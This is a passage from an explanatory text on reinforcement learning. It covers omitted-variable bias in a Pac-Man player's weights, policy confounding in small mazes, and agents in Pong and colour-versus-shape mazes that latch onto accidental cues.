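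The player's high win rate suggests that boards like this seldom decide a game in the exercise, so it is hard to tell from the win rate that a feature is missing.

### How the ghost weight absorbs the cost of traps

Although the player has no feature for traps, traps can still affect its weights. A trapped Pac-Man often has a ghost next to him, so the ghost feature can become a proxy for the trap.

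To calculate the size of this effect, suppose the program learns from the *return* of each move, the total reward that followed it, as Sutton and Barto's general form of the update allows. With enough small updates, the weights approach a *least-squares* fit, which minimises the average squared difference between the estimates and the actual returns.

Let x be 1 when a ghost is adjacent and 0 otherwise, and let d be 1 when the move leads into a trap and 0 otherwise. Suppose the actual return is

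y = b₀ + b_x x + b_d d

where b_x is the effect of a ghost and b_d the effect of a trap. The player has no feature for d, so it can only fit y ≈ c + wx. The weight w follows in three steps, where Var(x) is the variance of x and Cov(x, d) is the covariance of x and d, which is positive when they tend to occur together:

1. The least-squares weight is w = Cov(x, y) / Var(x).
2. Substituting the formula for y gives Cov(x, y) = b_x Var(x) + b_d Cov(x, d).
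3. Dividing by Var(x) gives w = b_x + b_d Cov(x, d) / Var(x).

The constant c is the average return minus w times the average of x. Adding random variation to y would not change the result on average, as long as the variation is unrelated to x.

Econometricians call the extra term b_d Cov(x, d) / Var(x) *omitted-variable bias*. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) traces the formula to Cochran in 1938, with a special case in Fisher's work of 1925. *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) explains that the bias is the effect of the omitted variable on the outcome multiplied by the coefficient on the included variable when it is used to predict the omitted one. If either is zero, there is no bias.

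In a constructed example, 20 of 100 moves have a ghost adjacent, and 10 of those 20 lead into traps. Of the other 80 moves, 4 lead into traps. A ghost carries a penalty of 100, a trap carries a penalty of 200, and there are no other rewards or penalties.

- The average of x is 0.20 and the average of d is 0.14. Both are 1 in 0.10 of the moves.
- Cov(x, d) = 0.10 − 0.20 × 0.14 = 0.072.
- Var(x) = 0.20 × 0.80 = 0.16.
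- w = −100 − 200 × 0.072 / 0.16 = −100 − 200 × 0.45 = −190.
- The average return is −100 × 0.20 − 200 × 0.14 = −48, so c = −48 + 190 × 0.20 = −10.

The 0.45 is the difference between the share of traps among moves with a ghost adjacent (50%) and among other moves (5%). The ghost weight therefore includes 45% of the return lost to a trap. The table compares the player's estimates with the actual returns.

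| Type of move | Number | Actual return | Estimate | Error (actual minus estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ghost, no trap | 76 | 0 | −10 | +10 |
| Trap, no ghost | 4 | −200 | −10 | −190 |
| Ghost, no trap | 10 | −100 | −200 | +100 |
| Ghost and trap | 10 | −300 | −200 | −100 |

The player avoids ghosts too strongly and barely avoids traps. If it has to choose between passing a ghost in an open corridor and entering a trap with no ghost nearby, it estimates −200 for the ghost and −10 for the trap. It picks the trap and loses 200, when it would have lost only 100 by passing the ghost.

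The ghost weight also depends on how often traps and ghosts coincide in training. If 14% of moves led into traps whether or not a ghost was adjacent, the ghost weight would be correct at −100, and the constant would account for the average loss from traps, 28 per move. If traps occurred on 60% of moves without an adjacent ghost and on none with one, the ghost weight would be +20. The player would then prefer to move next to ghosts, because in that maze a nearby ghost means there is no trap. As in the gridworlds, a player that learns while it plays can change these proportions itself.

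A more flexible function approximator would not remove the bias. The estimates of −200 and −10 are already the average returns with and without a ghost, so a neural network given only the ghost feature would learn the same two numbers. *Long Story Short* (Chernozhukov, Cinelli and colleagues, 2021) extends the theory of omitted-variable bias to flexible machine-learned models.

Learning a model of the game first does not help either if the model is linear and uses the same features. In *An Analysis of Linear Models, Linear Value-Function Approximation, and Feature Selection*, Parr, Li and colleagues (2008) prove that two ways of valuing a fixed policy give exactly the same weights. One learns the weights directly, by methods related to the update above. The other fits linear predictions of the next reward and the next features, then calculates the values those predictions imply.

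### The same weights in a maze without traps

Another maze has no traps, a ghost gives a reward of −190, and every move gives a reward of −10. The return is −10 − 190x, so the least-squares fit gives a ghost weight of −190 and a constant of −10. The player learned these same weights in the maze with traps, but here they are correct.

Many other mazes would produce these weights. For any trap penalty T up to 200, the same mix of moves gives a ghost weight of −190 and a constant of −10 if the ghost penalty is 190 − 0.45T and the penalty for every move is 10 − 0.05T. With T = 100, for example, the ghost penalty is 145 and the move penalty is 5. Someone who has only the weights cannot tell which of these mazes the player trained in, or whether the maze had any traps.

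The list of features shows that the player has no feature for traps. But it also has none for the current score or the colour of the ghosts, and the weights do not show which of these omissions matters. A tester cannot find out just by watching the player choose moves, because it enters dead ends equally readily in both mazes. It loses 200 points by doing so in one maze and no extra points in the other, so the tester also has to look at the outcomes.

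Outside knowledge can help. An inspector who knew from the rules that the penalty for a ghost is 100 would have reason to question a weight of −190. Chernozhukov and colleagues show how to bound the possible bias using a judgement about how much the omitted variables could explain, which has to come from someone who knows the subject.

Readable weights are more informative about the features the player does have:

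- A weight of zero means that the player ignores the feature. If the ghost weight were zero, the number of adjacent ghosts would have no effect on its choices.
- An unexpected sign suggests an error or a proxy. The ghost weight of +20 above is an example.
- An unexpected size can suggest that a feature has absorbed the effect of something else, provided the inspector knows roughly what the weight should be.

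Comparing sizes also requires attention to scale. DeNero and Klein divide the distance to the nearest pellet by the number of squares on the board, because the updates would otherwise diverge. On a board of 200 squares, moving one step closer to a pellet changes the feature by only 1/200. A weight of −200 would therefore add just 1 point per step, while a weight of −190 on the ghost feature would take away 190 points for each adjacent ghost. (Their code also divides every feature by ten, which does not affect the comparison.)

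### What prediction errors reveal

In the maze without traps, every estimate equals the actual return, so every prediction error is zero. In the maze with traps, the errors range from −190 to +100, with a root mean square of about 59. We can therefore tell the two mazes apart by looking at the errors, but not by looking at the weights.

An inspector who only averages the errors could still miss the problem. Among the 20 moves with a ghost adjacent, half the errors are +100 and half are −100. Among the other 80, the 76 errors of +10 exactly cancel the four of −190. A least-squares fit with a constant always balances its errors like this, so the average error is zero both with and without a ghost. To find the problem, the inspector has to look at the spread of the errors or group them by something the player has no feature for. The average error is about −126 for moves that led into a trap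 and +20 for other moves. Adding a trap feature and fitting again gives the correct effects, −100 for a ghost and −200 for a trap, and reduces every error to zero.

Q-learning usually works with a shorter-range error, the *Bellman error*, which is the gap between the current estimate and the sum of the expected next reward and the discounted estimate for what follows. Parr and colleagues show that, for a fixed policy, this error has two parts, one from failing to predict rewards from the features and one from failing to predict the next features. A dead end mostly causes the second kind of failure. Entering it carries no immediate penalty, but a few moves later there is a ghost next to Pac-Man that could not be predicted from the earlier features.

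The two parts of the Bellman error can cancel out. Parr and colleagues point out that if the only feature were the true value of each board, the Bellman error would be zero even though that feature could not fully predict the next reward or its own next value. Features can therefore predict poorly what will happen next and still be good enough for estimating value.

Parr and colleagues also analyse methods that repeatedly add the Bellman error as a new feature. Their analysis assumes that the probabilities of moving between states are known, which separates the limits of the features from the noise in a sample of games. A Pac-Man program would also have to calculate the new feature on boards it had never encountered. To detect a trap, it would have to examine the walls and possible escape routes, which the original features left out.

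Robotics researchers have used poor fit as a warning in a similar way. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) considers a robot arm that infers a person's goal from demonstrations and from pushes on the arm. If the person's goal depends on something that none of the robot's candidate goals include, the robot cannot discover this by comparing the candidates with each other. It therefore also estimates how well its best explanation fits what the person did, and learns less from the input when the fit is poor.

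An agent can recognise that its features fit poorly without knowing which feature is missing. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018), an earlier paper on the same problem, found that a robot did less unintended learning when it learned less from corrections that its features explained poorly. But the paper acknowledges that the robot should ideally identify the missing feature and add it to its model, which is hard to do from a single correction because so many features could be missing. A Pac-Man player has the same difficulty after one unexpected death, because a dead end, a second ghost or bad luck could have caused it.

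### When prediction errors are misleading

Random outcomes can produce the same errors as a missing feature. Suppose a maze has no traps, but a move next to a ghost loses either 100 or 300 points with equal probability, and any other move loses 200 points one time in twenty and nothing otherwise. Over many moves, the fitted weights are again −190 and −10, and the errors have the same sizes and frequencies as in the maze with traps. But if the outcomes are truly random, no feature of the board could predict them.

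An inspector could test whether a bad result is due to chance by restarting the game from the same board and repeating the same move. If the ghosts follow fixed rules, a trap gives the same result every time, while a random penalty varies. If the ghosts move randomly, the result of entering a trap also varies, so the inspector would have to repeat the move many times on boards with and without a dead end and compare the averages.

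Adding features until every error disappears is risky. Weld illustrates this with five cases in which a ghost is one step away. Pac-Man dies in four and survives in one. Weld adds the game score as a feature and offers an absurd rule, that a nearby ghost kills Pac-Man unless the score is a prime number. The rule doesn't fit the five cases, since Pac-Man dies at a score of 211, which is prime, and survives at 301, which is not. With enough irrelevant features, though, a program could find a rule that fits past games perfectly and fails in new ones.

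Prediction errors also cannot reveal a danger that was absent from training, such as pedestrians for a car that never encountered one. If training had contained no traps, the player would have learned a ghost weight of −100 and a constant of 0, with no prediction errors. A small sample can miss a rare danger in the same way. Traps with no ghost nearby make up 4% of the moves in the example, so a random sample of ten moves has about a 66% chance of containing none, and therefore of missing the largest error, −190.

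Bellman errors also compare one estimate with another, so they can be zero when both estimates are wrong. *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?* (2022) warns against relying on them, particularly when the data come from a different policy, and emphasises the effect of finite data. Suppose a record of Pac-Man's moves down a corridor stops before the ghost catches him, and no recorded move earns a reward. If the player estimates a value of 0 for every square, every recorded Bellman error is zero, even if the corridor always ends in a loss of 500.

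## Maze agents that stop using information they need

The Pac-Man player cannot learn about dead ends because its programmers left them out of its features. A neural network forms its own features during training, so it can also stop using information that it still receives. In *Bad Habits*, Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek study this in three small mazes. In each, the agent settles into a routine that makes a necessary piece of information redundant as long as the agent follows the routine, and then stops using that information. They call this *policy confounding*.

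### The Frozen T-Maze

In the first maze, the agent starts on the left and has to reach one of two goals on the right, a green one or a purple one. An episode goes as follows:

1. At the starting cell, the agent receives a green or purple signal, which gives the colour of the correct goal. It does not receive the signal again.
2. The agent moves through the maze and observes its location at every step. Its network also receives a stack of past observations, so the signal stays among its inputs.
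3. Each step carries a penalty of 0.1. The correct goal gives a reward of +1 and the other goal −1.

While the agent is still wandering, it needs both the signal and its location, because it could be in any cell after either signal. Once it has found the shortest routes, it goes up after a green signal and down after a purple one. These two routes share only the starting cell, so the agent's location after that cell shows which signal it received. The rule "on the upper path, go to the green goal" then earns as much reward as one that uses the signal, so location can serve as a proxy for the signal. The maze has other routes that are just as short, and the proxy would fail if the agent used routes that overlap.

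To test the agent, the researchers add ice in the middle of the maze, which makes the agent slip between the upper and lower paths. Suppose the signal was green and the agent slips onto the lower path. If it still uses the signal, it can head for the green goal, but if it relies on its location, it continues to the purple goal and gets −1.

The agent could also have taken this lower route after a green signal in the original maze, but it had stopped doing so, and the ice only forces it back. Coping with such routes is called *out-of-trajectory generalisation*, where a trajectory is a sequence of states and actions. Suau (2024), in *Leveraging Factored State Representations for Enhanced Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning*, describes such routes as trajectories that the agent never or rarely takes.

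*Bad Habits* illustrates the idea with an office robot that fetches coffee from one room and photocopies from another. When the direct corridor to the coffee machine is blocked, the robot goes through the printer room and comes back with a photocopy instead of coffee. A wet floor would be a different kind of problem, because the robot has never driven on one.

### What the agent can leave out

A state is a list of variables, and a representation φ keeps some of them and drops the rest. In the Frozen T-Maze, the state is the full history of locations, actions and signals.

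A representation is *Markov* if the variables it keeps predict the reward and the next features as well as the full state does. For every state s, every action a and every possible next feature value z:

R(s, a) = R(φ(s), a)

Σ P(s′ | s, a) = P(z | φ(s), a), where the sum covers all next states s′ with φ(s′) = z

This is the strictest of the five conditions for merging states in gridworlds. A Markov representation is *minimal* if removing any one of its variables would stop it from being Markov. In the Frozen T-Maze, the minimal representation consists of the starting signal and the current location.

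A representation is *π-Markov* if the same two equations hold for the states that policy π visits and the actions it takes there. For an agent that keeps to its two shortest routes, location alone is enough after the first step. An agent that never moved would need no variables, since its reward and position would never change.

To compare the two definitions, the researchers use the *do-operator*, a notation from causal inference for setting a variable by intervention. Let L be the agent's location. Under the best policy,

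R(L = green goal) = +1

because the agent reaches the green goal only after a green signal. But do(L = green goal) means placing the agent at the green goal whatever the signal was, so

R(do(L = green goal)) = +1 or −1.

Both cases lie on the same fibre, but an agent following the policy visits only one of them. A representation is *confounded* by a policy if, for some state and action, the do-operator changes the reward or the probabilities of the next features in this way. In statistics, a confounder is a common influence that makes two quantities correlated. Here the policy makes location correlate with the signal, because the agent's first move depends on the signal. If the agent moved at random, its location would be independent of the signal.

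The main theorem concerns a π-Markov representation that uses only some of the variables in a minimal one. Any such representation is confounded by π. The proof is by contradiction:

1. Suppose the smaller representation is not confounded. Then its predictions stay correct under the do-operator, so they hold for every state on each fibre, including states that π never visits.
2. The two Markov equations therefore hold everywhere, and the representation is Markov.
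3. But it lacks at least one variable of a minimal representation, and by definition no such subset is Markov.

The theorem doesn't imply that a network will drop the signal. A network that keeps both the signal and the location would earn just as much and, on the usual routes, predict rewards equally well, so neither the training return nor the prediction errors on those routes show which kind of network training has produced.

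A confounded representation can rely on a variable that a minimal one would never contain. *Bad Habits* gives the example of a gridworld in which the agent observes its location and the time. If the agent always starts in the same cell and follows the same route, it can infer its location and next move from the time alone, but a single delay would make those inferences wrong.

### A key and a detour

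In Key2Door, the agent must collect a key near the start of a corridor and then open a door at the far end. It observes only its location, so it must remember whether it has been to the key. During training it always starts at the left end, and on its best route it always has the key by the third cell. In the test it starts in the second-to-last cell without the key. An agent that has learned to infer from its location that it has the key goes to the door and cannot open it.

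Diversion shows that the problem doesn't depend on memory. The agent crosses a grid with seven columns and two rows, and it observes seven bits for the column and one for the row. The best route stays in the top row, so the row bit never changes along it. In the test, a diversion sign forces the agent into the bottom row. An agent that ignores the row bit acts as if it were still in the top row, even though its current observation contains its exact position. Training on a narrow set of routes produces this failure, which is a form of encoder loss.

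### Which agents lost the information

The researchers compared two learning methods, PPO and DQN. PPO, a widely used policy gradient method, is *on-policy*, meaning it learns only from what the current policy has just done. DQN is *off-policy*, meaning it also learns from older experience stored in a *replay buffer*. The researchers trained agents with each method, using 10 random seeds per method, and tested them at intervals in both the training mazes and the altered ones.

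| Training set-up | Result in the altered mazes |
|---|---|
| PPO | Return rises, then falls, in all three |
| DQN, buffer of 100,000 experiences | Best possible return in all three |
| DQN, buffer of 10,000 experiences | Return falls in the Frozen T-Maze, with similar results in the other two |
| DQN, small buffer, exploration kept at 10% | Helps in the Frozen T-Maze and Diversion, but not in Key2Door |
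| PPO, 20% of actions replaced by random ones | Helps in the Frozen T-Maze and Diversion, but not in Key2Door |

The PPO agents' return rose and then fell, which suggests that they had learned to handle the altered mazes before they lost the ability. Buffer size matters because a full buffer discards its oldest experience first, so a small one soon contains only the latest, nearly identical routes. In the standard DQN runs, the share of random moves fell from 100% to zero over the first 20,000 steps, so no new variety entered the buffer after that.

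A later version of Key2Door suggests why noise failed there. *Breaking Habits* (Suau, 2025) calculates how often an agent near the door has the key. An agent that moves left or right at random has it on 83.2% of visits, because it has usually passed the key on the way. An agent that makes the best move 90% of the time has it on about 99.9%. A perfect agent with 20% of its moves replaced by a random choice between left and right also makes the best move 90% of the time (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5), so it would lack the key on only about one visit in a thousand. In the Frozen T-Maze, by contrast, a random move near the start can put the agent on the "wrong" path for its signal.

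Adding more noise has its own drawbacks. In a safety-critical task, the agent may not be allowed to try random actions. Noise can also change which policy is best. For example, a walker that sometimes steps at random should keep further from a cliff edge than one that doesn't.

### How the signal loses its influence

To check that the agents had stopped using the signal, the researchers gave the trained PPO network a stack of ten past observations from the Frozen T-Maze. They then changed only the signal in that stack, from green to purple, and compared the two sets of action probabilities, p and q. They measured the difference with the *KL divergence*, Σ p(a) log(p(a)/q(a)), which is zero when the probabilities are identical.

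Before training, the signal had almost no effect in any cell, with divergences around one millionth. After 10,000 steps, it had a strong effect in the top right cell. After 30,000 steps the effect there was weaker, and by 100,000 it had disappeared. Over the same period, the signal's effect at the starting cell grew. The finished agent therefore uses the signal to choose its first move and its location to choose the rest.

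This is strong evidence about what the policy uses, because only the signal changed. But the network's early layers could still carry the signal even if later layers ignore it. A linear probe could test for that.

The timing follows from how the training data change. While the policy is still changing, the agent sometimes takes the lower path after a green signal, and a rule based on location alone then gives the wrong answer. Once the agent settles on its two routes, those cases disappear from its training data. *Bad Habits* suggests that the network then forgets what it learned from them, as networks often do when training no longer includes old examples. The buffer experiment supports this explanation, because DQN agents that kept more of their old experience did not get worse. A designer who keeps the last network because its training return has not dropped may get one that handles detours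 worse than an earlier version.

*On the Structural Non-Preservation of Epistemic Behaviour under Policy Transformation* (Galozy, 2026) analyses a similar loss mathematically. Galozy measures how much an agent's choice of action varies with its internal information, such as memory, when the current observation stays the same. Galozy proves that training weakens this dependence if one kind of situation dominates training and the changes that improve performance there also point in the direction that reduces the dependence fastest. This condition is sufficient but local, so the theorem doesn't establish how often real training runs meet it.

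### Giving rare failures more weight

Suau returned to the three mazes in 2025 with a possible remedy. A policy gradient method multiplies each update by a number that reflects how well the action turned out. This can be the action's value Q, or its *advantage*, which is Q minus the average value V of all the states that share the same features:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(φ(s))

In the 2025 version of Key2Door, the observation shows whether the agent has the key. Opening the door with it gives a reward of +1, and reaching the door without it gives 0. Suppose an agent beside the door ignores the key and considers only its location. Moving right has a Q-value of 1 with the key and 0 without it, but the advantages depend on how often each case occurs:

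| Chance of making the best move | Visits with the key | Advantage of moving right with the key | Advantage of moving right without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 83.2% | 0.305 | −0.695 |
| 0.7 | 98.2% | 0.040 | −0.960 |
| 0.9 | 99.9% | 0.006 | −0.994 |

With raw Q-values, every successful trip to the door reinforces moving right, while a trip without the key has a weight of 0, so it changes nothing. With advantages, routine successes have very little effect and a rare failure strongly discourages the move. Suau proves that this holds generally, because the advantage equals the gap between an action's value and the average of the alternatives, multiplied by 1 − P, where P is the probability of that state and action among all those with the same features.

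With unlimited data, subtracting V would not change the average update. It matters in practice because training uses small batches, which may contain no visits without the key. Larger batches also helped agents trained on Q-values in Key2Door and Diversion, but had little effect in the Frozen T-Maze.

Agents trained on advantages did well in both the original and altered versions of all three mazes, while agents trained on Q-values did poorly in the altered ones. This seems to conflict with the earlier PPO failures, because PPO normally uses advantages. Suau suggests that those failures came from a common extra step that rescales the advantages in each batch to a standard size, which would enlarge the tiny weights on routine successes. When Suau switched the rescaling on in Key2Door, PPO again did poorly in the altered maze.

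It is less clear how the advantage helps in the Frozen T-Maze. The agents trained on advantages kept using the signal throughout the maze, but they also kept taking a variety of routes. If those routes overlap, location is no longer a reliable proxy for the signal, so the variety of routes may be why the agents kept using it. Suau draws no conclusion about more complex environments and says the advantage does not guarantee a sound representation.

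### Evidence from larger environments

The researchers designed these mazes to produce the effect, and *Bad Habits* leaves open how often it occurs in realistic settings. The paper does cite earlier results that look like instances of it. For example, in Atari games that always start and unfold in the same way, an agent can score well by memorising a sequence of actions without responding to the screen.

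*Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) found a similar shortcut in the video game Sonic the Hedgehog, where the agent earns rewards for moving right. Maps of which parts of the screen influenced the agent highlighted the timer and background objects such as clouds, which change as the character advances. An agent that could see only the scoreboard still reached the training target of 5,000 points, although this doesn't prove that an agent with the full screen ignored everything else.

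The largest failures come from simulated walking robots. In *Can Agents Run Relay Race with Strangers?*, Lan, Zhang and Hsieh (2023) trained 10 agents with each of several methods and let each agent take over partway through another's successful run. An agent failed if the robot then fell. The table gives failure rates for PPO and for SAC, an off-policy method that encourages exploration, when both agents had learned by the same method.

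| Robot | PPO, own runs | PPO, taking over | SAC, own runs | SAC, taking over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 3.9% | 81.6% | 0.9% | 38.0% |
| Walker2d | 0.0% | 70.1% | 0.8% | 26.9% |
| Hopper | 0.9% | 56.5% | 0.4% | 32.6% |
| Ant | 1.0% | 3.5% | 0.6% | 2.7% |

The four-legged Ant is much easier to balance than the others. In the Humanoid tests, each agent held its upper body differently, so an agent taking over had to correct an unfamiliar posture without falling. The SAC agents' value estimates partly predicted which attempts would fail. In Humanoid states taken from other SAC agents, the estimates averaged 103 where the new agent went on to fail and 305 where it succeeded, compared with about 590 in its own states.

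*Bad Habits* interprets these falls as a simple form of policy confounding. They show that an agent can do well on its own routes and fail on others in the same environment, but not that the network discarded information it once used, because these agents may never have learned to recover from the unfamiliar postures. The maze experiments are better evidence of that loss because they track the same agents as their performance rises and then drops. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, 2023) found that MuZero, a program that plans with a learned model of its environment, has trouble evaluating policies it has not encountered. The same caution applies to this result, which Suau cites as further evidence.

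### Broader training experience

Starting the agent from a wider range of states reduces these failures in larger environments too. Lan and colleagues started some training episodes from states the agent had visited earlier in training. In most settings this cut the SAC agents' failure rate after a takeover to less than a third, without more interaction with the environment.

Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues (2024), in *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation*, study the related problem of coping with new layouts. They illustrate it with a small cross-shaped maze in which the agent must reach the centre. Each of the four training versions has its own starting arm and background colour, so colour perfectly predicts the correct move along the best routes. A PPO agent learned all four versions but failed when the background had a new colour. If the agent also trains from the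 other arms in each version, every colour occurs with every move, so colour is no longer a useful cue.

However, more exploration is not always better. When Weltevrede and colleagues added random moves to a DQN agent's buffer in a four-room maze, the agent did slightly better on new layouts, but its value estimates became less accurate. As in the gridworlds, an error in one estimate spreads to others, and the estimates are unreliable in places where the agent has rarely followed its policy to the end.

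Explore-Go begins each training episode with a random number of exploratory steps. It leaves those steps out of the main agent's training and has the agent learn to reach the goal from wherever they end. PPO and DQN were trained on 200 layouts and tested on 200 new ones, and both did better on the test with Explore-Go. It also helped in a first-person maze where the agent could not see the whole state. Another method, which kept exploring throughout training, covered more of the four-room maze, but its value estimates were less accurate and it did worse on the new layouts.

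## Pong and maze agents that follow an accidental cue

The agents in *Bad Habits* stopped using a signal because their own routine had made it redundant. An environment can also supply two cues that identify the same thing throughout training, whatever the agent does. The agent may then learn to use only one of them.

### An opponent that follows the ball

In the video game Pong, two players hit a ball with paddles that slide up and down, and each scores a point when the other misses. The game's built-in opponent keeps its paddle level with the ball, with a slight delay. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) reports a correlation of 0.996 between the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle, using positions sampled from 100,000 frames of random play. An agent can therefore position its own paddle by tracking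 the opponent's. The opponent's paddle may be a more reliable cue than the ball, because the ball flickers on the screen.

To find out which cue agents used, the researchers trained them on ordinary Pong for 20 million frames, then made the opponent invisible while it kept playing. The score is points won minus points lost, so it ranges from −21 to 21. In the table, the deep agent is a standard neural network that receives screen images. The other two are SCoBots, which choose actions through named concepts.

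| Agent | Score in ordinary Pong | With the opponent hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Deep agent | 16.4 | About the level of random play |
| SCoBot with all concepts | 17.2 | About the level of random play |
| SCoBot without the opponent among its concepts | 17.5 | Still able to play |

In ordinary Pong, random play scores −20.7 and a human player scores 14.6, so the deep agent went from slightly better than a human player to no better than random play. Agents trained with DQN also became unable to return the ball.

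This collapse doesn't by itself prove that the agents were following the opponent, because they had also never seen a screen with only one paddle. A better test keeps the opponent visible but breaks its link with the ball. Delfosse and colleagues built such a version, in which the opponent stops moving after it returns the ball. They cite their results from both versions as grounds for distrusting *importance maps*, which mark the parts of an image that most affect a network's output. The maps for these agents had highlighted both paddles and the ball, which suggested that the agents were playing for the right reasons. But these maps show only where the influential pixels are, and an agent that relies mostly on the opponent can still respond a little to the ball.

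### Reading and removing a concept

SCoBot stands for "successive concept bottleneck agent". A concept bottleneck forces a program to describe its input in terms a person can understand before it makes a decision. A SCoBot does this in three steps:

1. An object extractor lists the objects on the screen and their properties, such as position and colour. In these experiments it read them from the game's memory.
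2. A set of functions chosen by a person calculates relations between objects, such as the vertical distance between two of them.
3. An action selector chooses a move from these numbers. The researchers first train a small neural network for this, then train a decision tree to copy it.

A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no tests, so a person can follow the tests that led to any move. In a skiing game, for example, the SCoBot turned right because a flag was more than 15 pixels away horizontally. In Pong, the tests mostly concerned the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely left out the ball. These tests are more direct evidence of the problem than the collapse in score, and they are how the researchers discovered it.

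In the terms used for the braking car, two screens with the same distance between the paddles lie on nearly the same fibre, even if the ball is high on one and low on the other. Such pairs hardly ever occur in ordinary play. The SCoBot's concepts always include the ball's position, so a better object extractor would not have helped.

The researchers then removed the opponent from the list of objects and retrained the SCoBot. It scored 17.5, with no measurable loss in performance, and could also play with the opponent hidden. However, the agent now merges states that differ only in the opponent's position, so it has to respond to them in the same way and cannot aim away from the opponent. This matters little in Pong because steep shots are hard for the opponent to reach anyway.

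An extra reward can discourage the shortcut without removing any information. When the researchers rewarded a SCoBot for keeping its paddle level with the ball, it learned to play without relying on the opponent.

Pruning can lower an agent's score. In Boxing, the SCoBot scored 69.0 with a reduced set of concepts and 97.1 with the full set, while the deep agent scored 90.3. The method also requires many manual choices. Delfosse and colleagues define 13 kinds of property and relation, kept five of them for Pong, and made a separate selection for each of the nine games they tested. When they left out the relations, the decision trees did worse in six games. Their concepts also cannot describe a maze, which Ms. Pac-Man would require. A person who writes such a list can omit something important, just as the programmers of the Pac-Man player omitted dead ends, but people can check the list, which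 is an advantage over an ordinary network.

### One colour channel

A researcher can hide the opponent in Pong without hiding the ball, but the colour and shape of a single object are harder to separate. In 2022, Di Langosco and colleagues trained agents to reach a yellow line in a maze, then gave them a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. The agents reliably went to the gem, as if they had learned to look for the colour rather than the shape.

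Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) investigated why in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*. They trained over 1,000 agents in a simplified version of the maze and evaluated them on over 10 million episodes. The original game shrinks its images before the agent receives them, which made the line disappear about half the time but the gem only about a fifth of the time. The simplified version removes this difference, uses pure colours, and has small mazes without dead ends. A training run took about 40 minutes of processor time instead of 40 hours.

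The researchers measured an agent's preference as the share of 1,000 test mazes in which it reached one object before the other. Agents on their way to one object stepped on an invisible second object about 20% of the time, so the researchers counted 80% as a full preference. They also recorded the length of each episode to distinguish an agent with an unusual preference from one that was lost. A trained agent needed about 4 steps and a random one about 96.

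A colour image consists of three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. Yellow is red and green together. On a black background, the objects therefore appear as follows:

| Object | Red channel | Green channel |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow line (the goal in training) | Bright line | Bright line |
| Yellow gem | Bright gem | Bright gem |
| Red line | Bright line | Nothing |
| Green line | Nothing | Bright line |

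In training, the agent can find the yellow line through either the red or the green channel. Suppose it learns to use only green. When it later has to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, it cannot distinguish the red line from bare floor, so it detects only the gem. Training never required it to distinguish gems from lines, so it treats the gem as the goal. To an observer, this looks like a preference for colour over shape.

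The same agent behaves differently when it chooses between a green line and a yellow gem. In the green channel, the line is identical to the goal from training, while the gem has a different shape. An agent that uses only the red channel cannot detect the green line, so it goes to the gem. Among the first 100 agents, most preferred the gem to the red line, but many preferred the green line to the gem. Ramanauskas and Şimşek attribute this split to the channel each agent had learned to use.

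The researchers trained all 100 agents the same way, changing only the *random seed*, a number that determines the network's initial weights and the mazes it trains on. They suspected that the background textures had favoured one colour channel, so they trained another 100 agents with plain black backgrounds, which made the results for red and green lines more alike. When these agents had to choose between a red line and a green line, they split roughly evenly. Many had no strong preference, as expected if they used both channels.

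The channel explains much of the behaviour, but not all of it. If it explained everything, the agents that most strongly preferred green lines to red ones would also have most strongly preferred the gem to a red line. This relationship accounted for 56% of the variation between agents (R² = 0.56). One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the gem, so it may have learned something about shape.

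Rare exceptions are harder to plan for. The researchers trained 512 agents to reach a white line, which appears in all three channels, and tested each on 11 pairs of objects. Only one agent was highly capable and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. If one training run in 512 produces such an agent, a designer who trained and tested 100 agents would have about an 82% chance of finding none. Testing one agent thoroughly also reveals little about the next one trained by the same procedure.

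### Predicting which cue an agent will use

The red and green channels were equally good cues, so which one an agent learned to follow could be a matter of chance. When one cue is easier to learn than the others, it may be possible to predict which one the network will use. Brown and Young tested this in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (May 2026), using agents trained on one goal or on two goals in sequence.

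Each goal was one of 12 objects (a cross, plus, diamond or ring in black, red or blue). The researchers trained 108 agents with only the goal present, and another 190 in pipelines that included a second, unrewarded object. They tested every agent on 276 pairs of objects, some with a colour or shape that had never been a goal, and ran each pair 100 times. The agents' choices were largely consistent. A single score per object, fitted separately for each agent, predicted which object the agent chose more often in about 90% of the pairs not used to fit the scores.

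A feature is *salient* if training on an object with that feature makes the agent pursue other objects that share it. Brown and Young found that shape was generally more salient than colour, which fits earlier findings about convolutional networks, the type these agents used. The cross was the most salient feature and black the least. The maze walls were also black, so the colour did little to distinguish a goal from its surroundings, and agents trained on black goals relied on shape instead. An agent trained on a red cross preferred crosses to red objects, but one trained on a red diamond was an exception to the general pattern. It strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds.

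Earlier training also affects which features an agent pursues. Agents continued to pursue features of their first goal after training on a second goal that lacked them. When the two goals shared a feature, agents valued it more and learned less about the second goal's new features. For example, an agent trained on a red ring and then on a red cross can already reach the cross by following red, so it learns less about the cross's shape. Reversing the training order can change the agent's final preferences.

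To predict these preferences, Brown and Young simulate training with ten numbers in place of the network's 4.8 million weights. In the model, training raises the value of the goal to a fixed level, and other objects gain value to the extent that they resemble it. Let g be a list that marks the goal's colour and shape, and x the same list for another object. If all values start at zero and no second object is present, then after training to convergence

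value of x / value of g = (x · Kg) / (g · Kg)

K is a table of similarities between features, which the researchers fitted to the agents' behaviour. The entry for a feature paired with itself measures that feature's salience: 8.9 for the cross, 6.1 for the ring and the plus, 4.8 for blue, 4.5 for red, 3.5 for the diamond and 1.6 for black. Red is thus more salient than the diamond but less so than the cross, which matches the behaviour of the two agents with red goals.

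For an agent trained on a red cross, the fitted table gives:

- Red cross: 4.52 + 8.88 − 2 × 0.41 = 12.57. The small negative term is the similarity between "red" and "cross", counted twice.
- Blue cross: 7.87, or 63% of the goal's value.
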